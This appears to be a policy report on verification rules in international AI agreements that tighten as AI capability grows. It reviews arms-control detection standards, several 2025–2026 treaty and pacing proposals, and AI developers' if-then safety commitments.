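# Verification requirements that tighten automatically as evidence of AI capability accumulates

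## What it means for AI verification to tighten automatically

Verification is how one party to an agreement checks that another is keeping it. Governments have relied on it for decades in nuclear arms control, and researchers now study how it might work for agreements that limit AI development. Much of that research focuses on compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI models. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) points out that compute is easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main inputs, because it consists of physical chips.

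An automatic tightening rule is a clause, included in an AI agreement from the start, that raises the verification requirements once a stated condition is met, without new negotiation. The condition of most interest is a rise in AI capability. A treaty might begin with a few inspections a year and light reporting, then require frequent inspections and detailed records of chip use once measured capability crosses a level the parties chose beforehand.

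Without automatic tightening, negotiators have to choose one fixed level of strictness, and both very lax and very strict requirements are bad.

Strict verification exposes secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) uses as a test case a US-Chinese agreement under which each side must declare any training run above a set amount of compute. To check that a run stayed below the threshold, a monitor might want to know how many chips a site holds, how they connect, how busy they are and perhaps what they are computing. The same data could show how fast a rival can mobilise its compute, where its bottlenecks lie and which sites do national-security work. Some of the equipment needed for verification is also not yet available. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. *Mechanisms to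 Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) notes that physical inspection can often replace technical methods that are not yet feasible. However, relying on inspection means admitting more foreign inspectors to the sites.

Lax verification is cheaper and easier to agree to, but a state that keeps its word while a rival cheats may fall behind. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives this risk as the reason states may refuse limits they cannot check. Late discovery also helps little. Daley observes that if inspectors find a forbidden training run only after the developer has finished and copied the model, the discovery provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning.

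A third option is a schedule that tightens verification as evidence of AI capability accumulates. Each state accepts light checks now and binds itself to heavier ones later, so it exposes its most sensitive secrets only when there is reason to think that a hidden violation would matter more. Baker and colleagues expect verification to grow in importance as AI advances. Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise allow that more capable systems may require more ambitious approaches. An automatic tightening rule would oblige states to accept stronger verification when the evidence shows that AI has advanced.

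### How much verification is enough

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. On-site inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt a government should tolerate, and as Daley recounts, neither came from a technical expert. The treaty the two sides signed later that year left out underground tests, the one category that needed intrusive inspection.

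American officials developed a general test for such judgments. Its core idea, the adequacy standard, is that a violation must come to light before it matters militarily. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), the United States has in the past accepted a treaty as verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. New Paradigms Forum's *FMCT Verification* quotes Paul Nitze, an American negotiator of the 1980s, as saying that the aim was to find a violation in time to "deny the other side the benefit". The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* describes how US officials asked for "adequate" verification in the 1970s, and how the Reagan administration replaced that with a stricter test of "effective" verification that put more weight on on-site inspection.

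The standard does not require certainty. George Shultz, then US Secretary of State, told senators in 1988 that "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" (cited by Harack and colleagues). SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, had made the same point in 1985 and concluded that somebody therefore has to decide what scale of evasion would be militarily significant.

Detection probability is the chance that inspectors find a violation of a stated size within a stated time. A detection goal sets the probability *p* with which inspectors must find a violation of size *v* within time *t*. For example, a goal might require a 90% chance of finding ten hidden missiles within three months. "Strong verification" is not a detection goal, because nobody could tell whether inspectors had achieved it.

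The adequacy standard provides a basis for setting two of those numbers. The size *v* should be the smallest violation that would change the military balance. The time limit *t* should be no longer than the time the cheater needs to profit from the violation, minus the time the other side needs to respond. If a hidden missile force takes two years to become useful and a rival needs eighteen months to answer it, inspectors have six months to detect it. The probability *p* remains a political choice, as it was in 1963, though governments will usually want it higher when the danger is greater.

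Missile planners can try to estimate how many extra warheads would alter a war and how long a counter-programme would take. Comparable estimates aren't possible for AI, because nobody knows whether secret progress would be decisive, meaning that it would give one state a lasting advantage that others could not undo. If rivals can match a secretly trained model within months, *v* can be large, *t* can be generous, and a moderate *p* may be enough to deter cheating. If the model instead speeds up its owner's AI research so much that rivals never catch up, a single training run is already militarily significant, and no response will offset it once the model exists. The time limit is then at most the length of the run. NTI's *What Is Safeguards Effectiveness?*, a paper on nuclear safeguards, lists detection, its timeliness and the response to a violation among the things that can make an agreement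 viable, but in the decisive case there may be no effective response.

Daley states that the argument for mutual monitoring depends on neither side expecting a small lead to become a lasting monopoly. Under that condition, advance warning appeals to both. If a large enough lead is decisive, the state in front has little reason to join.

The numbers would also go out of date. As developers find more efficient training methods, the same compute produces a more capable model, so the smallest significant violation gets smaller. Daley adds that a developer can gain new abilities by letting an existing model compute for longer on each question, with no new training run to detect. A detection goal that was sensible when the treaty was signed could therefore become too loose while the treaty was still in force, even if both sides complied fully.

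An automatic tightening rule lets states sign an agreement without settling whether secret AI progress would be decisive. They need only agree on what evidence would make both of them more worried and how they would respond to it. Most of the rule's appeal is that it requires only this weaker agreement. The idea could fail mainly because it assumes that measurable capability rises along with the strategic value of cheating. Test scores might rise for years while the military balance stays the same. Worse, AI could become decisive before any agreed measure had changed much.

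### An example with two states

For concreteness, take an invented treaty between two states. Each state has 100 declared sites, meaning large computing sites that it has reported and opened to inspection. The treaty forbids certain training runs, and the parties agree that a serious violation would use two of the 100 sites. The schedule has three tiers, where a tier is one level of strictness with its own inspections, reporting duties and detection goal:

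| Tier | Violation to find | Required detection probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forbidden training at two of 100 declared sites | 50% |
| 2 | The same | 90% |
| 3 | The same | 99% |

The time limit in each tier is one round of inspections. In tier 1 a cheat has a 50% chance of getting through a round unnoticed, and in tier 3 a 1% chance. To keep the example simple, only *p* changes from tier to tier. A real schedule would probably shrink *v* and *t* as well, for the reasons above.

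The example is also incomplete, because the percentages in the table cover only declared sites. Baker and colleagues divide the verification of large-scale computing into two jobs: confirming that declared uses are what the state says they are, and confirming that there are no undeclared uses, including at hidden data centres. A treaty that tightened verification only at declared sites would mostly lead a state determined to cheat to build undeclared ones.

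### The five parts of a rule

The treaty clause that moves the two states from tier 1 to tier 2 might read: when the best AI model in either state scores above *L* on an agreed test, a joint panel certifies the result within *d* days, and inspectors must meet the 90% goal *m* months later. The clause has five parts.

1. The capability indicator is the measured quantity, here a test score. It could also be training compute, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP), or the speed of AI research.
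2. The trigger level is the value of the indicator at which the next step takes effect, here *L*.
3. The response is the change in what inspectors do and what states report, here whatever it takes to get from 50% to 90%.
4. The certifying body decides that the crossing has happened, here the joint panel.
5. The clock is the set of deadlines, here *d* and *m*.

A clause can read well even if its indicator, trigger level, certifying body or response is vague. If the response is only that the parties will "strengthen verification", reaching the trigger starts a negotiation, which the rule was supposed to avoid. If there is no certifying body, each state judges whether its own model has crossed the line, and a state that wants to avoid inspections will conclude that it hasn't. Failures of the indicator can be harder to notice. Daley asks when an advance in training efficiency makes an agreed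 compute threshold obsolete, and a rule based only on compute provides no way to tell. Proposed trigger levels are still tentative. If Anyone Builds It's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes many of its own numerical thresholds as guesses that need further study.

The certifying body will attract most of the political pressure. Daley expects opponents of any AI agreement to present every imaginable evasion as proof that the agreement is unverifiable, and to present hostile amendments as engineering requirements. A schedule fixed in advance prevents some of these disputes, because the parties have already agreed how strict verification must be at each level of capability. But they can still dispute whether a level has been reached. For disputes about evasion, Daley recommends a jointly trusted panel that works from threat models both sides accepted beforehand and publishes its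 ranges of uncertainty. A certifying body could copy that design. Daley does not think this removes the politics, since the panel's findings will reassure no one if the parties distrust it.

The clock matters because stricter verification takes time to build. Mobilisation time runs from a trigger to the day the stricter verification works in practice, with inspectors hired and trained, monitoring devices installed, and procedures tried out. It can be much longer than the deadline on paper. Daley notes that the Group of Scientific Experts, which developed and tested monitoring concepts for the later nuclear test ban, worked for two decades. If *m* is six months and the sensors for tier 2 exist only as research projects, the treaty will enter tier 2 on schedule, but inspectors won't yet have the sensors they need.

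### Three triggers that are easy to confuse

Inspections can become stricter for reasons that have nothing to do with capability, and arms control has more experience with the other reasons.

Suspicion of cheating can tighten verification. If power use at one of the 100 sites does not match the state's declaration, the other state may demand a challenge inspection, which is a visit in response to a specific doubt. Harack and colleagues distinguish these visits from random inspections to check ongoing compliance. Daley lists enhanced inspection among the graduated consequences that should follow a violation. This tightening applies to the state under suspicion and can end when the doubt is resolved.

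A capability trigger tightens checks without implying that any state has cheated. In the example, both states move to tier 2 when the best model in either of them crosses *L*, even if both have kept every promise, because the same hidden run at two sites would now be more valuable to whoever tried it. The stricter checks have no natural end date, since capability rarely goes back down. A government that mistakes a capability step for an accusation may resist it as a matter of honour. A treaty that allows stricter inspection only on suspicion of cheating will stay in tier 1 until somebody has evidence, which tier 1 checks are poorly equipped to find.

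The remaining trigger is a calendar date, on which tier 2 begins whatever has happened. Dates are hard to dispute and need no panel. Related staged controls go back to the first American plan to eliminate nuclear weapons, which Bernard Baruch presented in June 1946. SIPRI's *Verification* recounts that the plan's controls were to take effect in steps because the new international authority would need time to organise itself. The timing of those steps depended on when the inspectors were ready. Neither a date nor a readiness test responds to the technology, so a date that looks cautious when the agreement is signed may arrive a year after the capability it was meant to anticipate.

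A treaty can use all three triggers. In the running example, the states move between tiers only in response to capability, and a challenge inspection at a single site does not change their tier.

### Whether any agreement in force has such a rule

As of early December 2026, no AI agreement in force between states is known to contain an automatic tightening rule, and even the nearest candidates fall well short.

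The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled an AI dialogue for November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The report mentions no inspections or capability thresholds. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) describes no way to check this, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither side has explained how it will work. The two countries therefore currently have no verification arrangement that a rule could tighten.

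The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is a more formal instrument. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, calls it the first binding international treaty on AI and describes it as principles-based, with exemptions for most private-sector activity that will probably limit its effect. It has no provision for parties to inspect each other's computing sites. It did not appear to be in force by June 2026, when its entry in the Dutch government's treaty database (Verdragenbank, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*) listed 20 signatories, one ratification (by the European Union) and no date of entry into force. The signatories include the United States but not China.

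Agreements that would tie obligations to AI capability so far exist only as drafts and recommendations. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), for example, proposes a conditional treaty. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to draw up guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare verification measures.

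## Proposals that tie AI verification to capability

Researchers, campaigners and the head of one AI company have proposed rules that become stricter as AI becomes more capable. Most of these rules tighten limits on development, for example by banning large training runs or capping the compute a company may use for research. Fewer tighten verification. Either can change without the other. In the running example, the two states could halve the amount of training they allow at their declared sites while inspectors kept the same 50% chance of finding a violation. An automatic tightening rule for verification would instead leave the limits unchanged and raise that chance to 90%.

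Much of the debate in 2026 has used the term "pacing". In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, defines pacing as moderating when AIs above a given capability level appear in a given jurisdiction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what this would mean in practice, so opponents attack supporters over policies those supporters don't want, and supporters claim benefits that would never arrive.

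Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, distinguishes restrictions by whether they depend on a condition. Unconditional pacing applies the same restriction throughout, for example a permanent rule that companies may spend at most 10% of their compute on AI research and development. Conditional pacing applies only when some condition holds, such as a bad risk assessment or a model above a capability threshold, so a restriction may apply to one company but not another, or to the same company one week but not the next. Lifland also describes a "quasi-conditional" version, in which the restriction changes ad hoc in response to broad observations that nobody specified beforehand.

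An automatic tightening rule has to be fully conditional, with the parties writing down beforehand which observation leads to which step.

### Treaties with a compute threshold

Most treaty proposals use training compute as the capability indicator. *International Agreements on AI Safety* reviews proposals from 2023 onwards and finds thresholds of 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP, a 10,000-fold range. Some proposals set more than one threshold. Tolga Bilge's, for example, would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all development above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

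The same paper proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that does not specify a compute threshold. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set the threshold, decide how to count compute and revise the figure later. They could also add other measures to it. A model that exceeds the threshold would trigger three kinds of audit. Institutes or other public bodies would test the model during its development, with access to its inner workings. Auditors would also examine the developer's information security and its risk management, and accredited private firms could carry out these two audits. If the institutes concluded that the model posed an unacceptable risk, the state concerned would have to ensure that development paused.

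The audits are nearly automatic, because anyone with access to the records can count compute. Deciding whether to pause requires judgment based on tests that are still immature. The paper cites the UK institute's statement that evaluations cannot currently certify a system as safe.

It is also unclear whose judgment would count. Institutes may be able to run the most intrusive tests only on models from their own country, so they would have to recognise each other's results. In the running example, one state might have to rely on its rival's own testers to learn whether the rival's model had crossed the threshold and whether it was dangerous. When the paper appeared in March 2025, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese institutions together did similar work.

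The treaty requires closer scrutiny of models that use more compute, but no clause makes its checks between states more frequent or more thorough as AI advances. Those checks include customs data, reports of chip sales, remote monitoring of data centres, and routine or challenge inspections.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a far stricter treaty. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they want to halt progress towards AI that is much smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Their draft has these lines:

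- Below 10²² FLOP, developers may train models without oversight.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a state must report the run in advance, with its code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it in writing.
- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the draft bans training. For further training of models that already exist, the ban starts at 10²³.

The ban would begin slightly below the amount of compute used to train frontier models at the time. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit training based on the finished model's capabilities, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict those capabilities before training.

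This draft requires strict verification from the start. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common AI chip, must be in a declared facility under continuous on-site verification. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a cheat with one small hidden cluster could not easily carry out a banned run. If the treaty's technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance about some chips, their owner must switch them off. This clause tightens the regime without a new negotiation, but it is triggered by a failure of verification, regardless of AI capability.

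### Who may move the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold permits more capable models every year as training methods improve, so every serious proposal needs a way to adjust it. In the Conditional AI Safety Treaty, AI safety institutes adjust the threshold. Other proposals in the same review range from revising it at a yearly meeting of the parties in Geneva to revising it every couple of months.

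Of the proposals here, the MIRI draft has the most detailed procedure and links measured capability to verification most directly. An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, sits above a Coalition Technical Body led by a Director-General. The technical body may test new models from declared training runs. Under Article XIII, the results inform decisions about whether to revise the training limits, the cluster size threshold, the rules on verifying chip use and the restrictions on research.

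However, the results only inform a decision. Suppose the technical body tests a model trained with modest compute and finds it much more capable than expected. The Director-General can then do one of two things:

1. If waiting would be a security risk, the Director-General can change the compute thresholds, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change lasts thirty days. After that it needs the Council's approval, and either country can veto it.
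2. For anything else, including new verification methods at declared sites, the technical body proposes a change through the ordinary procedure, in which each country also has a veto.

The Council adopts changes only by consensus, so an emergency order lapses after thirty days unless both governments want to keep it.

Thirty days is also short for the work involved. Scher and colleagues mention that the cluster limit might have to fall from 16 H100s to 8. Their draft initially gives states 120 days to find and register their clusters and move them into declared facilities. If a second round took even half as long, the emergency order would expire before the additional chips were monitored.

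Scher and colleagues see the need for consensus as a strength because it protects the treaty from short-term pressure to weaken it, but it makes the treaty equally hard to strengthen. They want the treaty to be easy to tighten and hard to loosen, which the draft achieves only for those thirty days. Amendments to the main text also need consensus, and the parties hold a review conference only every three years, though Scher and colleagues say the interval may have to be shorter.

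An appendix to the draft describes six stages that superficially resemble the tiers of a schedule. In stage one, the United States and China issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips. In stage two, they exchange confidential yearly disclosures about high-consequence AI systems and notify each other before major training runs. In stage three, they negotiate limits and test verification methods, and in stage four the full treaty takes effect. Stages five and six cover research on how to build superintelligence safely, and then its development.

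Scher and colleagues call the sequence a hypothetical scenario and expect progress through it to depend on political will. No measurement triggers the states' move from one stage to the next. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) suggests that political will might come from an alarming crisis or near miss, a surge of public support, or policymakers understanding the dangers better. Rising capability could lead to all of these, but a panel could not certify any of them.

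The notes to the draft also include an idea for registering chips in stages. States would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. The stages are meant to match the inspectors' growing ability to search, but Scher and colleagues point out that the delay would give states more opportunity to hide chips.

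### Limits that follow measured capability

The AI Futures Project's August proposal is designed for the US government to carry out alone. Under the option most relevant here, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. They would have to publish most of the code and results from the safety research. The government would measure frontier capability, including that of unreleased models, and adjust the percentages. The AI Futures Project suggests using a single metric, such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

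Unlike either treaty draft, this proposal uses a direct measure of capability as its indicator. But the response is a change in compute shares, and the proposal has no table showing which score leads to which share, so it is quasi-conditional by Lifland's definition. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies check that the shares are correct, and a higher score would not give them more access.

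Another option in the same post is to let companies use AI models for AI research only if those models finished training some time earlier, perhaps nine months. This restriction gets stronger as progress speeds up, because a nine-month-old model is nearly as good as a new one when progress is slow but much worse when it is very fast. The text of the rule never changes, and nobody has to certify that a threshold has been crossed. A verification rule with the same property would be attractive, but it is hard to see what it would be, since inspections do not become more thorough by themselves when the technology moves faster.

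The AI Futures Project considers one option best in principle, but it is also the option that depends most on judgment. Independent assessors would estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would require the weighted average to stay below a limit, such as 1% a month. This targets that risk directly, whereas a constant compute share gains most of its extra time at relatively low capability levels, when the time is worth less. But assessors can be wrong, companies will press them to find low risk, and a government could use the process to punish a company it dislikes. A compute share is a worse proxy for danger but much easier to check. Rival states would probably care more about ease of checking, because neither would trust the other's risk assessors.

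The project's international plan, *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), relies on strong verification to deal with that distrust. States can put this verification in place fairly quickly, if they have prepared for it, by retrofitting chips so that the chips can run existing models but not train new ones. The plan would also make all AI research public. The AI Futures Project estimates that a slowdown by the United States alone could gain at most a year or so, because China would catch up, while an international agreement could gain years and possibly decades. A rule that has to stay suitable through several jumps in capability is therefore mainly useful in an international agreement.

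In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), starting with verification. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the evaluators the key to making any pacing commitment verifiable and compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Their access does not depend on a capability threshold. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

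In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five elements for US legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, while rejecting a pause as infeasible and undesirable. Two of the five depend on capability. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, the law would block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless their developers had made matching gains in safety and security. It would also make companies wait (60 to 90 days, per Amodei) before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Government or licensed private testers could block both releases and internal training.

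Once a law defined "significantly more capable", the waiting period would apply almost automatically. Deciding whether gains in safety match gains in capability would take much more judgment. In both cases, development slows down while evaluators' access stays the same.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to the September essay, arguing that the industry should not police itself, and notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The November plan partly answers this by letting government or licensed testers block models. A gap between law and voluntary action remains, as Parekh reports that Anthropic's own waiting period is 14 days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, disagrees more deeply. Amodei believes that careful work can make the risks very small, while Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate.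 If Mowshowitz is right, a developer could satisfy every condition in such a law and still build something dangerous.

### Inspections that no government has to request

*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, contains the most automatic trigger of these proposals. The paper came out of a research sprint on arms control and AI held by Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in April 2026. It draws on a database of past treaties to design a new inspection organisation with three layers. First, a monitoring network would continuously collect power-grid data, chip export data, patterns in cloud use and whatever technical data companies volunteer. Second, inspectors would visit sites when something looked wrong or a state asked, and would visit the top tier of facilities routinely. Third, certain anomalies in compute use would automatically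 set off a challenge inspection.

If a sensor reading can start an inspection, no government has to make an accusation. This matters politically because, the researchers write, states in past treaties have not called for challenge inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful patron.

This would avoid a problem in the MIRI draft, which requires the consensus of the Executive Council for a challenge inspection. The Council's founding members are the United States and China, so each could veto an inspection on its own territory. The draft also limits such inspections to 20 a year in any one country, unless the Council agrees to change the number. Twenty inspections would cover a fifth of the declared sites in the running example, but only if the inspected state consented to each one.

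The Uppsala trigger responds to suspicion rather than capability. If both states' models became ten times more useful for weapons research while power use stayed normal, the trigger would not activate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recognise that AI changes on cycles of 6 to 24 months and that inspection procedures would need continuous revision, but propose no rule for revising them. They also leave the calibration of the automatic triggers for later.

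### Which proposals tighten verification itself

| Proposal | Indicator | What becomes stricter | Who decides | How automatic | Does verification tighten? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International Agreements on AI Safety* | Training compute, then audit results | Audits of the model; a possible pause | Safety institutes; states enforce | Audits yes, pause no | For single models, not between states |
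| Scher and colleagues | Training compute; tests of new models | Training limits; the range of chips and runs under monitoring | Technical body, with US and Chinese vetoes | Fixed lines yes; revisions lapse after 30 days without consent | In part |
| AI Futures Project, August proposal | Capability index | Share of compute left for AI research | US government | No, adjusted by discretion | No |
| Amodei, November proposal | Capability thresholds; arrival of a much stronger model | Permission to train, deploy or use the model | Government or licensed testers | Waiting period mostly, the rest no | No |
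| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Anomalies in compute use | On-site inspection of the suspect site | New treaty organisation | Yes, once calibrated | Yes, but on suspicion |

None of the proposals in the table has a detection goal, so none can specify how much more likely inspectors should be to find a violation after a step than before it. The MIRI draft comes closest to an automatic tightening rule. Lowering the 10²² line brings more training runs under inspection, and lowering the cluster limit brings more chips under monitoring, so both changes strengthen verification as well as the limits. The draft would become an automatic rule if it were amended so that specified test results obliged the Director-General to act and the resulting change stayed in force until both countries agreed to undo it.

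Most of these proposals tie limits to capability but keep verification constant, because their designers mostly had companies in mind or wanted strong verification from the first day. A company must accept whatever auditors its government sends. Verification that tightens over time is mainly useful when a party is free to refuse and will accept intrusive checks only once it sees why they are necessary.

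### The case for strict verification from the start

Scher and colleagues reject waiting for evidence of danger before imposing limits, and their reasons apply to verification too. Developers cannot reliably predict when a dangerous capability will appear, so a trigger based on such evidence may come too late. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, inspectors must monitor inference (running the finished model) as well as training, which requires more invasive checks. Meanwhile, AI chips continue to spread, and governments that come to see the strategic value of AI may build secret data centres.

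The argument about inference has become more pressing since the draft appeared. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to advance AI research substantially just by running, but that a model able to automate much of AI development would change this. In September 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If so, a treaty signed today could not rely on monitoring training alone, and its first tier would have to be more intrusive than that of a treaty signed a year ago.

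Scher and colleagues also argue from an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. To keep the same assurance about what a hidden cluster could produce, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third as large every year, so a threshold of *C* today would become *C*/3ⁿ after *n* years.

If *C* is 10,000 H100s, roughly the smallest data centre that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate, the line falls to about 3,300 chips after one year, 1,100 after two and 120 after four. Below 100, they expect finding clusters may become quite difficult. A schedule that tightens on time could therefore reach a level that inspectors cannot enforce in a little over four years. Progress also comes in jumps. By the same estimates, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the necessary compute by a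 factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of progress. The MIRI draft restricts research as well as training because the line can stay where it is if methods stop improving.

This seems a strong argument against leaving the search for hidden chips to a later tier, but a weaker one against having any schedule at all. Delay makes chips harder to find, because there will be more of them in more places, but it does not make a rival's training code harder to read in the same way. Reading that code also exposes far more than finding chips does. The states in the running example could register chips and search thoroughly for undeclared sites from the beginning, while intensifying inspections inside the 100 declared sites by tiers.

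Starting with strict verification is difficult because governments have to agree to it. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will does not exist, and that their verification measures risk leaking sensitive information. They try to reduce that risk by allowing more automated checks and less physical access at sensitive sites, though they admit that states may see unequal treatment as unfair. The AI Futures Project argues that waiting has political risks too. A government that plans to wait for a milestone may change its mind before AI reaches it, or consensus that AI has reached it may come only after AI has passed more dangerous ones. Starting early also gives institutions practice, so the whole team favours piloting moderate measures now, although its members disagree about whether aggressive pacing should begin today.

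Choussat and Khoja argued in August 2026 that auditors should get broad access now, without waiting for new verification technology. This looks feasible within one country. The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors backed by government enforcement should be enough for domestic rules, and Amodei reports that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. But the AI Futures Project expects the United States and China to have more trouble agreeing on auditors than one government would have choosing them. For an agreement between the two, it wants more tamper-resistant hardware, such as devices that monitor network traffic, because a state can interfere with equipment in ways a company probably would not. Scher and colleagues think ideal on-chip monitoring that could withstand a competent state may take two to five years to develop. Until then, they would use inspectors with physical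 access to the chips.

Lifland gives another reason why the first tier cannot be too light. Nearly every conditional rule needs a restriction that applies when someone fails the condition, and a company can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on unmonitored compute. Lifland therefore wants audited reports of how companies use their compute before any limits take effect.

The same problem affects the trigger in an automatic tightening rule. In the running example, both states move to tier 2 when the best model in either of them scores above *L*. A state that wanted to stay in tier 1 could train its best model at an undeclared site and submit a weaker one for testing. Tier 1 verification must therefore be good enough to reveal that AI has crossed *L*, in addition to providing the 50% chance of catching a violation that the two states accepted.

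## How developers' if-then commitments work and what became of them

Since 2023, AI companies have made if-then commitments about their own models, promising that if a model reaches a stated capability, stated safeguards will be in place. These commitments resemble an automatic tightening rule. No AI treaty offers comparable experience, so the companies' record is the best available evidence of what happens to a capability trigger as models approach the capability.

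### A model that can replace a weapons expert

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop if-then commitments in 2023, explained them in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American foreign-policy think tank. His main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a tripwire capability, which the model reaches when it can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon.

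Under the "then" part of the commitment, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the learned numbers that make the model work, so that terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy or even store the model until it can, which probably means pausing development as the model nears the tripwire.

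People who expect this capability soon and people who expect it never can accept the same commitment. If the sceptics are right, it requires little more of them than some testing. An automatic tightening rule appeals for the same reason to states that disagree about how decisive AI will be.

The testing is difficult, though, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would ask novices to build a weapon with the model's help and compare them with a control group. Researchers can substitute a harmless pathogen, or have a human expert play the part of the AI to learn where novices need help, but these studies are slow and expensive. Most tests in 2024, such as questions about biology, were much easier than the real task. A model that fails an easy test is probably far from the tripwire, but passing one doesn't show that a model is close.

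### How three companies wrote it down

By mid-2024 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks like this, and sixteen companies had said they would have one before a 2025 summit in France.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which the company modelled loosely on the US biosafety levels for dangerous organisms. More dangerous capabilities required a higher level, with tighter security and stricter controls on use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable.

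Under its original Preparedness Framework, OpenAI graded models as low, medium, high or critical in four categories of risk, after allowing for safeguards. It could deploy a model only if it was graded medium or below, and could develop it further only if it was graded high or below. In April 2025, OpenAI simplified the framework to require sufficient safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and during development as well for models with Critical capability.

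Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework listed Critical Capability Levels, but in 2024 the company chose the safeguards for each level case by case. In February 2025 it added a recommended level of security for each.

All of these frameworks have an indicator, a trigger level and a response, although most trigger levels describe what a model can do without giving a number. Each company certifies itself. The frameworks set an order of events rather than a schedule. Safeguards must come first, and a model that is ready before they are has to wait.

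### The trigger that fired

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025. Karnofsky, who joined the company that January and later led the redrafting of its policy, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic acted because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of helping novices build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-resourced randomised controlled trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. OpenAI similarly applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had the capability.

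Karnofsky calls the gap between these two kinds of evidence a "grey zone" and thinks a model could stay in it for a long time. A treaty clause therefore needs to specify whether inspections tighten when a model enters the zone or only once it has passed through. If the two states in the running example agree to tighten inspections when AI "becomes dangerous", the more reluctant one can object for years that the danger is unproven. With a trigger based on a score passing *L*, the panel only has to read the score, and the governments don't have to agree on what it implies.

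The promised safeguards mostly followed. The main one was a set of classifiers, AI filters that block requests for help with these weapons even when users try to trick the model. The classifiers needed cooperation from teams across the company, including those that run the production systems, handle customer complaints and work with partners who resell the models. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have achieved this level of protection without something much like the policy. This is an insider's judgment about what would otherwise have happened, but the explanation is plausible: once leadership had publicly declared the goal, anyone who endangered it met resistance.

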